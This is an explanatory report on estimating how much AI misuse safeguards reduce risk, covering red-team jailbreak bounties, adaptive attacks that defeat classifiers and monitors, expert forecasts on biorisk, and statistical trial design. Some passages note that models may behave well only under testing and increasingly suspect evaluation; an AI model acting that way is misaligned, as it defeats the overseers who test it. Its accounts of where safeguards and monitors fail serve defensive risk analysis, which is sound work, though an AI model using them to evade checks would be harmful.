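Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The result depends on several assumptions, some of which a developer can check much better than others.

| Assumption | Can a developer check it? |
|---|---|
| The tested safeguards match the deployed ones | Yes, by comparing configurations and testing the live system |
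| The test requests represent what offenders would ask | Partly. Experts can check that every stage is covered, but they see few real offenders' requests |
| Red teamers are at least as able as real offenders | Partly, from their skills and pay, and later from jailbreaks that outsiders find |
| The model behaves the same way in tests as in use | Only indirectly |
| Offenders make the same requests as before, but more slowly | Hardly at all before release |
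| The number of attempts stays fixed | Only from later records |

Deployed safeguards sometimes differ from the ones tested. In the red-teaming exercise of Sharma and colleagues, an error in how the developers had connected the classifier let users receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after it had flagged an answer. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak resulted from this error. For eleven months, Anthropic failed to run its classifiers on contractors' conversations, which was a larger mismatch of the same kind.

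To make sure red teamers are good enough, Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards, paying them bonuses for success, and giving them no shares in the company. A public competition adds a wider range of people. These measures make it plausible that the red team outperforms a novice, but organised criminals and governments may have more skill, money and patience than the red team.

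A red team that is much better than the offenders makes a safeguard look less effective than it would be against them. A developer can safely use such an underestimate in a safety case, because it only has to show that the risk is below a limit. In a ranking, the underestimate can place the safeguard too low. If an analyst uses a cautious figure for the classifier and a realistic one for monitoring, the company may buy monitoring when the classifier would have reduced risk more for the same money.

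The assumption about the model's behaviour is the hardest to check directly, because a model that behaved well only during tests would look fine in them. Clymer and colleagues argued in May 2025 that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to make that argument again for every new model.

### Fixed tests and persistent attackers

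The share of attacks a safeguard blocks can fall sharply when attackers adapt. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes recent defences whose developers reported almost no successful attacks on fixed tests, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats this as a general pattern and accepts results only from attackers who know which defence they face, except for one defence that was too expensive to test this way. A company that took the fixed test as an upper limit and the adaptive test as a lower one would know only that the share of attacks blocked was between about 0.1 and 1.

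A safeguard can perform much worse on new attacks, even if nobody has adapted them to it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers on 1,445 prompts, some of them harmless. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections correctly, but only 33.8% of the 145 prompts Young wrote for the study. A likely reason is that its training data included the public prompts or similar ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts, so a buyer who compared only overall accuracy would have missed its main advantage.

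Longer conversations have a less predictable effect. Cisco's *proprietary problems* tested 15 models against single-message attacks and attacks that continued over several turns. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4, while multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations, so an analyst can't apply one standard correction to every single-message result. Fixed tests can also greatly overstate how well monitors work. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one monitor missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests, but up to 23% after researchers optimised the attacks.

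#### Thousands of hours against one developer's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of persistent red-teaming against a single line of classifiers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of them got answers to all ten target questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

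This early version refused far more requests than later ones, so its result is weak evidence about a product that customers would accept. The refusal rate of more than 95% on automated tests came from a different version, which was practical to deploy. A company that quoted both results together would imply that one version had achieved both, which no test has shown.

Cunningham and colleagues later tested the same type of classifier at a setting that refused 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, along with two newer designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it got useful answers to all eight.

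| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None among the paid participants |

The second design appears twice as strong as the first, but the evidence is weak. If the two were equally strong, the second would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. Although the last row shows zero, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues then built a production system, and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak for it.

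Even a perfect measurement of the hours needed to find a jailbreak would still have to be converted into an effect. In the calculation with 100 novices, a jailbreak that took 27 hours to find would give the safeguards an effect of 0.10 if no accounts were banned.

#### The same attacks in more skilled hands

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared safeguards across companies in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled attacks from 67 known building blocks and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field.

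| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5's safeguards, 6% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of those that experts put together. The experts used the same building blocks and didn't tailor their combinations to a particular model. A test that used only random combinations would have greatly overestimated how well Grok's safeguards withstand a skilled attacker.

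The two zeros do not rule out undiscovered weaknesses. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at more than 100 million, so at that rate more than 300,000 would work. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. The costs assume that the attacker uses FAR.AI's tools. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), these costs measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anybody would pay for it.

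If attackers blocked by the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 could get the same help from Grok 4.5, those safeguards would prevent much less harm than their test results suggest.

### How results change between models

By its 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Finding one for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute attributes such gains mostly to the effort that companies put into their defences, and found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks.

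Although seven hours is about 40 times as long as ten minutes, the safeguards don't necessarily prevent 40 times as much harm, or even a large share of the harm. With the 100 invented novices, a delay of seven hours gives an effect of about 0.03. The institute expects novices to take far longer than its experts. If they took 20 times as long, the delay would be 140 hours and the effect would be 0.51. A red team of only experts can't measure how much longer novices take, so a company that wanted to use expert hours would also need to watch some novices try.

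The gains also vary by type of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. In 2026, the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026). An analyst therefore needs a separate effect estimate for each type of misuse, even when one classifier handles them all.

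Developers' own tests show large changes from one model to the next. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, in cybersecurity or any other field. The two results are compatible. OpenAI presents its figures as evidence that the model itself refuses better, and separate classifiers add protection. An attack can also succeed on many individual requests without reaching the 75% that FAR.AI requires for a universal jailbreak. Still, an analyst who saw only one of these results would have a very different impression of GPT-5.6 Sol depending on which one it was.

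Newer models don't always have better safeguards. Grok 4.5 blocked all ten universal biology jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

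People also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Without an agreed definition, an analyst can't tell whether a new report should lower the estimate of a safeguard's effect.

Newer models are also harder to monitor, as Forkast reports of GPT-6 Astra, and they more often suspect that they are being tested, so measured effects become outdated. Developers can slow this by retesting. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks it had found in earlier testing and added new rounds of automated red-teaming. The reruns can show that old weaknesses remain fixed, but only the new rounds provide evidence about previously untried attacks. A risk model should therefore list the AI model version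 and the date of the latest test beside each effect, so that the company knows when to replace the estimate.

### How precise the classifier's test must be

In the invented deployment, the company doesn't need to know the classifier's effect exactly. It only needs to know which set of safeguards is cheapest. Let m be the share of misuse that gets past the classifier, which is 1 minus its effect. With everything else fixed, the overall costs are:

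Classifier alone = $600,000 + $5,000,000 × m

Classifier and identity checks = $1,000,000 + $2,500,000 × m

Classifier and monitoring = $1,100,000 + $2,000,000 × m

All three = $1,500,000 + $1,000,000 × m

Identity checks and monitoring = $1,900,000

The thresholds for the classifier's effect are m = 0.16, where the first two costs are equal; m = 0.20, where the second and third are equal; and m = 0.40, where the third and last are equal.

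| Classifier's effect | Cheapest set | Overall cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.84 | Classifier alone | Less than $1.4 million |
| 0.80 to 0.84 | Classifier and identity checks | $1.4 to $1.5 million |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | Classifier and monitoring | $1.5 to $1.9 million |
| Below 0.60 | Identity checks and monitoring | $1.9 million |

As the classifier gets weaker, it leaves more risk for a second safeguard to remove. Identity checks become worth buying first because they are cheaper, but as the classifier weakens further, monitoring becomes the better purchase because it is more effective. When the classifier's effect falls below 0.60, it is no longer worth buying. Identity checks and monitoring together leave $1 million of risk, so a classifier that costs $600,000 breaks even at an effect of 0.60. Buying all three safeguards is never the single best option, although it ties for best with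 two others at 0.60.

Suppose the company believes the effect is 0.9 and buys only the classifier. If that estimate is wrong, the consequences depend on how far off it is.

| True effect | Cost with the classifier alone | Cost of the cheapest set | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | $1,500,000 | $1,450,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.70 | $2,100,000 | $1,700,000 | $400,000 |
| 0.50 | $3,100,000 | $1,900,000 | $1,200,000 |

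An estimate of 0.9 is 0.06 above the nearest threshold, so the test's margin of error has to be smaller than 0.06. If the test attacks are independent and representative, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives how many attacks are needed.

Attacks needed = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.06² ≈ 96

About 100 attacks would be enough. An estimate of 0.82 would require far more, because thresholds lie only 0.02 above and below it.

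Attacks needed = 1.96² × 0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,400

The company should not run the larger test for this decision alone. Between 0.80 and 0.84, buying the classifier and monitoring costs at most $20,000 a year more than the best set of safeguards, and preparing and grading the extra attacks could cost that much.

Testing a classifier takes more attacks when attackers are persistent. Suppose each misuse attempt in the risk model stands for a person who makes ten independent tries. The classifier must then block 98.27% of single tries to stop 84% of these people, and 98.95% to stop 90%. Telling these two rates apart takes about 860 test attacks, compared with 96 if each person tries only once. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so the classifier may need to block even more.

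A larger sample of attacks doesn't help if the sample is unrepresentative. Young reports a 95% confidence interval of 83.4% to 87.1% for Qwen3Guard-8B, which is narrow but still includes the 84% threshold. The mix of prompts matters much more than this sampling error. Suppose we treat Young's accuracy figures as shares of misuse blocked, so that the invented company's classifier blocks 91.0% of familiar attacks and 33.8% of new ones.

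Effect = 0.91 − 0.572 × share of attacks that are new

| Share of attacks that are new | Classifier's effect | Cheapest set |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | Above 0.84 | Classifier alone |
| 12% to 19% | 0.80 to 0.84 | Classifier and identity checks |
| 19% to 54% | 0.60 to 0.80 | Classifier and monitoring |
| Above 54% | Below 0.60 | Identity checks and monitoring |

Young's test set contained 10% new prompts, which would put the company in the first row. But that percentage depends on how many prompts Young wrote, so it doesn't measure how often attackers use new ones. The company would have to learn the real share from its usage records or ask experts to estimate it.

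## Effects estimated by experts and from records of use

Analysts also use expert judgement and usage records to estimate other quantities that laboratory tests can't measure, such as how many attackers there are and how much harm they do.

### Asking experts how much safeguards help

In expert elicitation, an analyst asks several people for a numerical answer to the same precisely worded question, then combines the answers. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The respondents then answered again under various assumptions about what large language models (LLMs) could do and which safeguards were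 in force. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the median expert's answers.

| Assumption | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

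An analyst can get two different effects from the last two rows.

Effect on all risk = 1 − 0.4 ÷ 1.25 = 0.68

Effect on the risk added by AI = (1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89

AI safeguards can reduce only the risk that AI adds. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request, and this screening can also stop attackers who never used AI. A risk model that includes attackers both with and without AI should therefore use the 0.68 estimate or, better, a separate effect for each group.

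Neither number estimates the effect of a measure that one AI company could adopt alone. The AI safeguards in the question were protection against jailbreaks and a requirement that the most capable models stay proprietary, so that nobody could download them. The screening in the question was a legal requirement in the major economies. Its effect depends on how many DNA suppliers comply, because a buyer can go to one that doesn't check orders. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers must screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully.

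There is also a statistical problem with calculating an effect from medians. Suppose three experts give these answers.

| Expert (all figures invented) | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.20 |
| Second | 1.25% | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| Third | 10% | 1% | 0.90 |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.90 |

The median risks are the same as in the study and give an effect of 0.68, but the median expert believes the effect is 0.90. An analyst should calculate the effect for each expert before combining the answers.

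### Why a combined estimate doesn't give the dependency

The 0.4% figure applies to AI safeguards and screening together. To enter them separately in an annotated risk model, the analyst needs the effect of each alone, and can then calculate the dependency between them from the combined figure. Small changes in the separate effects greatly change the calculated dependency.

| Effect of each alone (invented) | Risk with one of them | Risk with both, if independent | Dependency implied by 0.4% |
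|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.75% | 0.45% | −0.17 |
| 0.43 | 0.71% | 0.41% | About 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.63% | 0.31% | 0.28 |

If experts estimated that either measure alone would lower the risk to 0.75%, their answers would imply that the two measures strengthen each other. An estimate of 0.63% would imply that they overlap substantially. Few people can tell these probabilities apart for an event that has never happened.

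Safeguards on the AI system and screening could plausibly overlap or reinforce each other. They overlap if each mainly stops the least capable attackers. But AI could also help attackers get around screening, a danger that Righetti (2025) discusses in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, and safeguards on the AI system would then make screening work better. Tran and colleagues' rules allow only for overlap, so the analyst would have to treat the two measures as a bundle if they reinforce each other.

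### Checking experts against a laboratory trial

No AI-enabled biological attack has happened, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, so nobody can score forecasts of such attacks. Researchers can still check whether the same forecasters predict related events well.

The experts underestimated the pace of AI progress. The institute surveyed them between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, and most thought that AI wouldn't match the top team on the virology test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched it by April 2025. The median expert's estimate of the annual risk once AI reached that level was about 1.5%.

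A trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, provided a harder check. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three core tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs, and removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models. Before the results came in, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

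| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Almost everyone expected LLMs to help, but the trial found no significant difference. If the two arms were about equal in size, five people succeeded without LLMs and four with them. With so few successes, LLMs could still have raised the success rate by up to about 6 percentage points, which would nearly double it. The median forecaster expected an increase of 15 points, well above that limit.

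The superforecasters came closest to the actual percentages. The groups were small and the differences between the superforecasters and the experts were not statistically significant, but the same order appeared in more than 75% of the simulated samples that Parry and colleagues drew from the data. For a risk model, the ratio between the two arms matters more than the percentages. The superforecasters' medians imply that LLMs double the success rate, while the virologists' medians imply that LLMs raise it by a third. The virologists were closer to the actual ratio, so it isn't obvious which group an analyst should ask.

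Practice at forecasting probably matters as much as knowledge of the subject. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* attributes differences in overconfidence partly to how often people learn whether their forecasts were right. Weather forecasters, who learn this every day, are well calibrated, but experts on engineered epidemics almost never get that feedback.

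#### From laboratory skill to outbreaks

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. By then AI had passed the virology test, yet the median was no higher than the earlier panel's baseline. The comparison is loose because the respondents were different and the question had changed slightly, but it suggests that experts' predictions of how an event would change their beliefs can be a poor guide to what experts believe after it happens.

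After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. However, the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, which may partly explain the convergence, and they could have converged on a wrong number.

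The most useful answers for an analyst concern a hypothetical repeat of the trial. If 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. An analyst could then suppose that a safeguard brought the success rate back from 25% to 5%.

Effect on laboratory success = 1 − 5 ÷ 25 = 0.80

Effect on outbreaks = 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.57

The second number is lower because laboratory skill is only one cause of outbreaks. The forecasters' definition also includes accidental leaks, for instance, which a safeguard against malicious novices wouldn't prevent. An analyst who applied a safeguard's measured effect on skill directly to the final harm would overestimate the safeguard's benefit.

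### How the uncertainty grows along the path

Righetti, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, estimated the risk from individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. The estimate starts with the number of people who have the means, then multiplies it by the shares who could make the virus, avoid being stopped, and want to try. The result is multiplied by the chance that an attack causes an epidemic and by the number of deaths.

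Righetti considered an AI system that enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus and also helps to plan an attack. Without further mitigations, the estimated annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and supplied their own numbers. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, but in several cases two people's 90% ranges didn't overlap.

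The reviewers became less certain at each step from making a virus to causing deaths. Their typical range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, 100 for the probability of an epidemic, and 1,000 for expected deaths. Righetti considers the evidence strongest for the number of potential actors and the severity of epidemics, and weakest for how many people would want to attack and whether their virus would work. Better biological evidence alone won't resolve this uncertainty, and it is hard to get. Experts at a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that variable data and the role of hands-on knowledge make AI's contribution difficult to measure.

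Righetti values the added harm at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. A 100-fold range is too wide to settle the choice facing the invented company with three safeguards, for which buying only the classifier is best across a 12-fold range of baseline risk. The uncertainty matters less when the stakes are very high. Even if the harm is $10 billion a year, a safeguard that removed 1% of it would be worth $100 million a year. At this scale, most safeguards on an AI system easily justify their price, and the choice between them depends almost entirely on which removes more risk. However, one developer accounts for only part of the total harm.

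### SaferAI's panel and its simulated experts

For cyberattacks, SaferAI asked its panel to estimate each factor of the risk separately. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The panel worked on one of the nine risk models, which describes ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered alone again. Each round had 50 questions, one for each of the model's ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability.

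The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this could partly be an artefact, because a probability can't exceed 1 while a number of attackers has no upper limit.

The effect of a safeguard also lies between 0 and 1, so experts on a panel may seem to agree more than they do. Suppose one expert estimates a classifier's effect at 0.90 and another at 0.99. The first expects ten times as much harm to get through as the second, even though their estimates look close.

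Experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range. For each expert, Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the other experts' guesses. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline supplied with the question, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

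A panel like this takes weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues also tried simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and had it answer as each one. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were all 70% lower, the total risk would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the human figure, or about 37 times lower. In the study's comparison, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimate.

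Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this may only be because five descriptions given to one model don't produce five independent opinions. They sometimes expected a more capable AI to help attackers less, even though they were told that it could do everything the weaker one could. Simulated experts are a cheap way to fill in a first draft of a risk model or to find the factors that deserve a human panel. Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and that warning applies to a ranking that changes when the analyst swaps one source for the other.

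The panel's figures for current AI assume that attackers have unrestricted access to it. To estimate a safeguard's effect, an analyst would have to ask the panel again about the same AI with the safeguard in place. Three safeguards, each present or absent, give eight combinations, and 50 questions for each would make 400. The analyst can ask fewer questions by covering only the factors that a safeguard changes.

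### What bans and incident reports can show

A company that already runs a safeguard has records of what happened. These records are valuable for drawing the risk graph, but they rarely show the safeguard's effect.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | A minimum number of abusers, and how often they come back | Abusers whom nobody detected |
| Incident reports | Which harms occur, and by what route | Harms that nobody reported or connected with AI |
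| Threat reports | Attackers' aims, and the stages at which they use AI | Operations that stayed hidden |

The number of bans depends on how much misuse there is and on how much of it the company finds. If bans rise from 500 to 800 in a year, monitoring may have improved considerably, with the company catching 80% of 1,000 abusers instead of 50%. Or monitoring may not have improved at all, with the company still catching 50% while the number of abusers rose from 1,000 to 1,600.

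The company could look for undetected misuse by reviewing a random sample of the traffic that its monitor didn't flag. At the invented chat service with 10 million requests a year, the monitor missed 200 of the 1,000 attempts at misuse, or about one in every 50,000 unflagged requests. To find ten of them, reviewers would have to read about 500,000 requests, which takes more than 8,000 hours at a minute each.

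A cheaper method compares two independent ways of finding abusers. Suppose the monitor identifies 80 abusers, victims report 50, and 40 are on both lists. The monitor found 40 of the 50 abusers victims reported, so it seems to catch 80% of all abusers, which implies a total of about 100. But careless abusers are probably easier for both the monitor and the victims to notice, in which case the true total is higher than 100 and the monitor catches less than 80%.

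Even a complete count of misuse can't show a safeguard's effect without a comparison. Suppose known frauds fall from 100 to 60 in the year after the company installs a classifier, an apparent effect of 0.4. If frauds fell by 20% over the same period on services that changed nothing, the company would have expected 80 without the classifier.

Effect = 1 − 60 ÷ 80 = 0.25

If the company also introduced identity checks in the same month, the 0.25 measures the combined effect of both safeguards, and the records don't show how much each contributed. Developers often introduce safeguards together, typically when they release a new model, which also changes the baseline.

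### What conventional security has that AI lacks

Analysts of ordinary computer systems can sometimes estimate a safeguard's effect from records by comparing many similar accounts or companies, some with the safeguard and some without. The best-studied example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for further proof of identity. Challenges that relied on the owner's device stopped all the automated attempts and over 94% of those that began with phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks someone into revealing a password. Questions about personal knowledge stopped 73% of automated attempts but as few as 10% of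 those based on phishing. The study also measured the burden on honest users, 52% of whom failed to sign in at first, though 97% got into their accounts within a short time. Ranking safeguards requires measures of both protection and burden, and here both come from the same system. The main gap is hijackers who never faced a challenge because their logins didn't look suspicious.

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared Microsoft business accounts with and without multi-factor authentication. They used accounts that had shown suspicious activity and reviewed some by hand. They estimated that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. The second comparison is fairer in one respect, since attackers already had a password for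 every account in it. But multi-factor authentication was not assigned at random. Organisations that switch it on probably take other precautions too, and these may account for some of the estimated reduction.

In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims and found a far smaller effect. Companies that used multi-factor authentication for all critical data, remote logins and administrator accounts were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack.

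Effect = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.29

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Microsoft's researchers counted accounts and Marsh McLennan counted companies. An attacker who can't log in to an account may still get into the company through unpatched software. In a risk graph, the 0.99 applies to the event "attacker takes over an account" and the 0.29 to "company suffers a successful attack". An analyst who applied the 0.99 to the second event would underestimate the residual risk by a factor of about 70. The insurance figure also has weaknesses, because companies report their own security and those with one good control tend to have several.

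AI developers could compare accounts in the same way, but they lack data on outcomes. Google can often establish later that somebody hijacked an account, whereas a chatbot company that receives a request for a persuasive email usually never learns whether anyone lost money because of it. Insurers could eventually provide some of this data if claims recorded whether attackers had used AI and which system, though victims seldom know.

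### Staged rollouts and random assignment

A developer can create a comparison group by switching a safeguard on for randomly chosen accounts first and for everyone else later. Both groups then use the same model over the same period and differ only in whether they have the safeguard. Rolling the safeguard out region by region is easier to organise but gives weaker evidence, because misuse may be growing faster in one region than another.

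The developer should assign whole accounts or organisations instead of single requests, because an attacker whose request fails will send it again. It also needs to measure misuse in both groups by the same method, and that method can't be the safeguard itself.

Attackers who move between accounts can distort a trial's result. Suppose two equal groups would each suffer 50 frauds a year, and the company introduces identity checks for one of them. The checks stop 25 frauds, but all 25 fraudsters open accounts in the unprotected group and succeed there. The trial shows 25 frauds in the protected group and 75 in the other, an apparent effect of 0.67, although the total is still 100.

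Random assignment also needs enough incidents. In the invented deployment with three safeguards, 100 attempts a year would cause harm if nothing blocked them. If half of the accounts had the classifier, the company would expect 5 incidents a year in that half and 50 in the other, and would see the difference within months. Once every account has the classifier, only 10 incidents a year remain. Testing identity checks on half of the accounts would then mean comparing about 2.5 incidents a year with 5. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.5 takes roughly 70 incidents in total, so the trial would last about nine years.

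The company could shorten the trial to about a year by counting all 100 attempts a year that get past the classifier, including the nine out of ten that cause no harm. Risk graphs offer this advantage in general, because events early in the path are more common than the final harm, so trials can measure effects on them sooner. For epidemics or other catastrophes, only a trial that counts these earlier events could ever produce a result.

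Withholding a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons from half of all users would be hard to defend. But a developer that can't launch a safeguard everywhere at once could choose the order at random, or it could compare two strictness settings that it considers equally acceptable. Anthropic had an unplanned comparison during the eleven months when its classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations. That comparison would be of little use for estimating effects, because contractors are not a random sample of users and type things for different reasons than other users do.

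No developer seems to have published a randomised trial of how much a safeguard reduces real misuse. Anthropic's classifier research measured wrongly refused requests on real traffic, but measured protection with red teams. A ranking based on those numbers would combine a drawback observed in real use with a benefit observed only in tests.

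## When safeguards fail together

Even if a company knew the exact effect of each safeguard, it couldn't calculate the risk left after using two together without knowing how often both miss the same attempt. The calculations for the invented deployment with three safeguards assumed that the misses are independent. If the classifier and the monitoring team tend to miss the same attempts, buying both leaves more risk than calculated.

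### Independent misses and the limits on overlap

A safeguard's miss rate, m, is 1 minus its effect. If two safeguards miss attempts independently, the share that gets past both is the product of their miss rates. Suppose the classifier in the invented deployment turns out to have an effect of 0.7 instead of 0.9, while monitoring still has an effect of 0.6.

Joint miss rate if independent = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

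The deployment faces 100 attempts a year that would cause harm if nothing blocked them. The classifier misses 30 of these and monitoring misses 40, but the two numbers don't determine how many attempts get past both. Monitoring might stop all 30 of the classifier's misses, or it might stop none of them. Whatever the correlation, the joint miss rate must lie within these bounds:

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

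The lower bound on how often two safeguards fail together matters only when both are weak. If one safeguard misses 70 of 100 attempts and the other misses 60 of the same 100, at least 30 get past both.

| Overlap between classifier and monitoring | Harmful attempts that get past both | Residual risk | Overall cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $1.1 million |
| As expected by chance | 12 | $600,000 | $1.7 million |
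| Complete | 30 | $1,500,000 | $2.6 million |

The classifier alone costs $2.1 million overall, so adding monitoring could save the company $1 million a year or waste $500,000. Testing each safeguard separately can't narrow this range, no matter how many attacks the company uses.

The range of possible joint failure rates is much wider for a large stack of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together in 10% of cases, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

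### What the dependency number can express

In an annotated risk model, the dependency d describes the overlap. If the classifier has effect e₁, monitoring has effect e₂, and the classifier shrinks monitoring's effect by d, then:

Joint miss rate = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂(1 − d))

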